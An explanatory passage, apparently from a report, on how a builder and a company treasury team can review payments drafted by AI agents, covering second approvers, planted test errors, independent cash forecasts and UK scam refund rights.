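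Suppose the builder also uses an agent, which drafts a £12,000 payment for roof tiles. He ordered the tiles, saw them arrive and knows the supplier, so he may be a better reviewer than a bank employee. But he approves payments in the evening after a day on a roof, and he has no second approver. If he refuses, the supplier may also stop delivering and hold up his next job. He could reduce the pressure by approving large payments on a fixed morning each week and asking suppliers for payment terms that allow it. If his business is small enough to count as a microenterprise, he has the same refund rights as the homeowner after a scam, because the UK scheme treats microenterprises as consumers (Frontier Economics, 2026).

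A company's treasury team can meet more of the conditions than either of them. It can have one person instruct the agent and another approve the payment, use separate devices, and plant test errors every month. For a £12,000 payment to a contractor, it may have a purchase order, a site manager's report and a day to decide.

A proposed transfer is harder for the team to check when the agent bases it on its own forecast. The team can confirm the account and the amount, but to check whether a subsidiary will be short of cash on Friday, someone has to make a forecast without the agent. Few teams will do that for every transfer, though they could do it for the largest. Refusing a transfer always carries risk too, because blocking one that was needed could leave a subsidiary unable to pay its staff. A junior analyst who refuses a transfer that the finance director wants needs written authority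 to do so, and a director who will accept the refusal.
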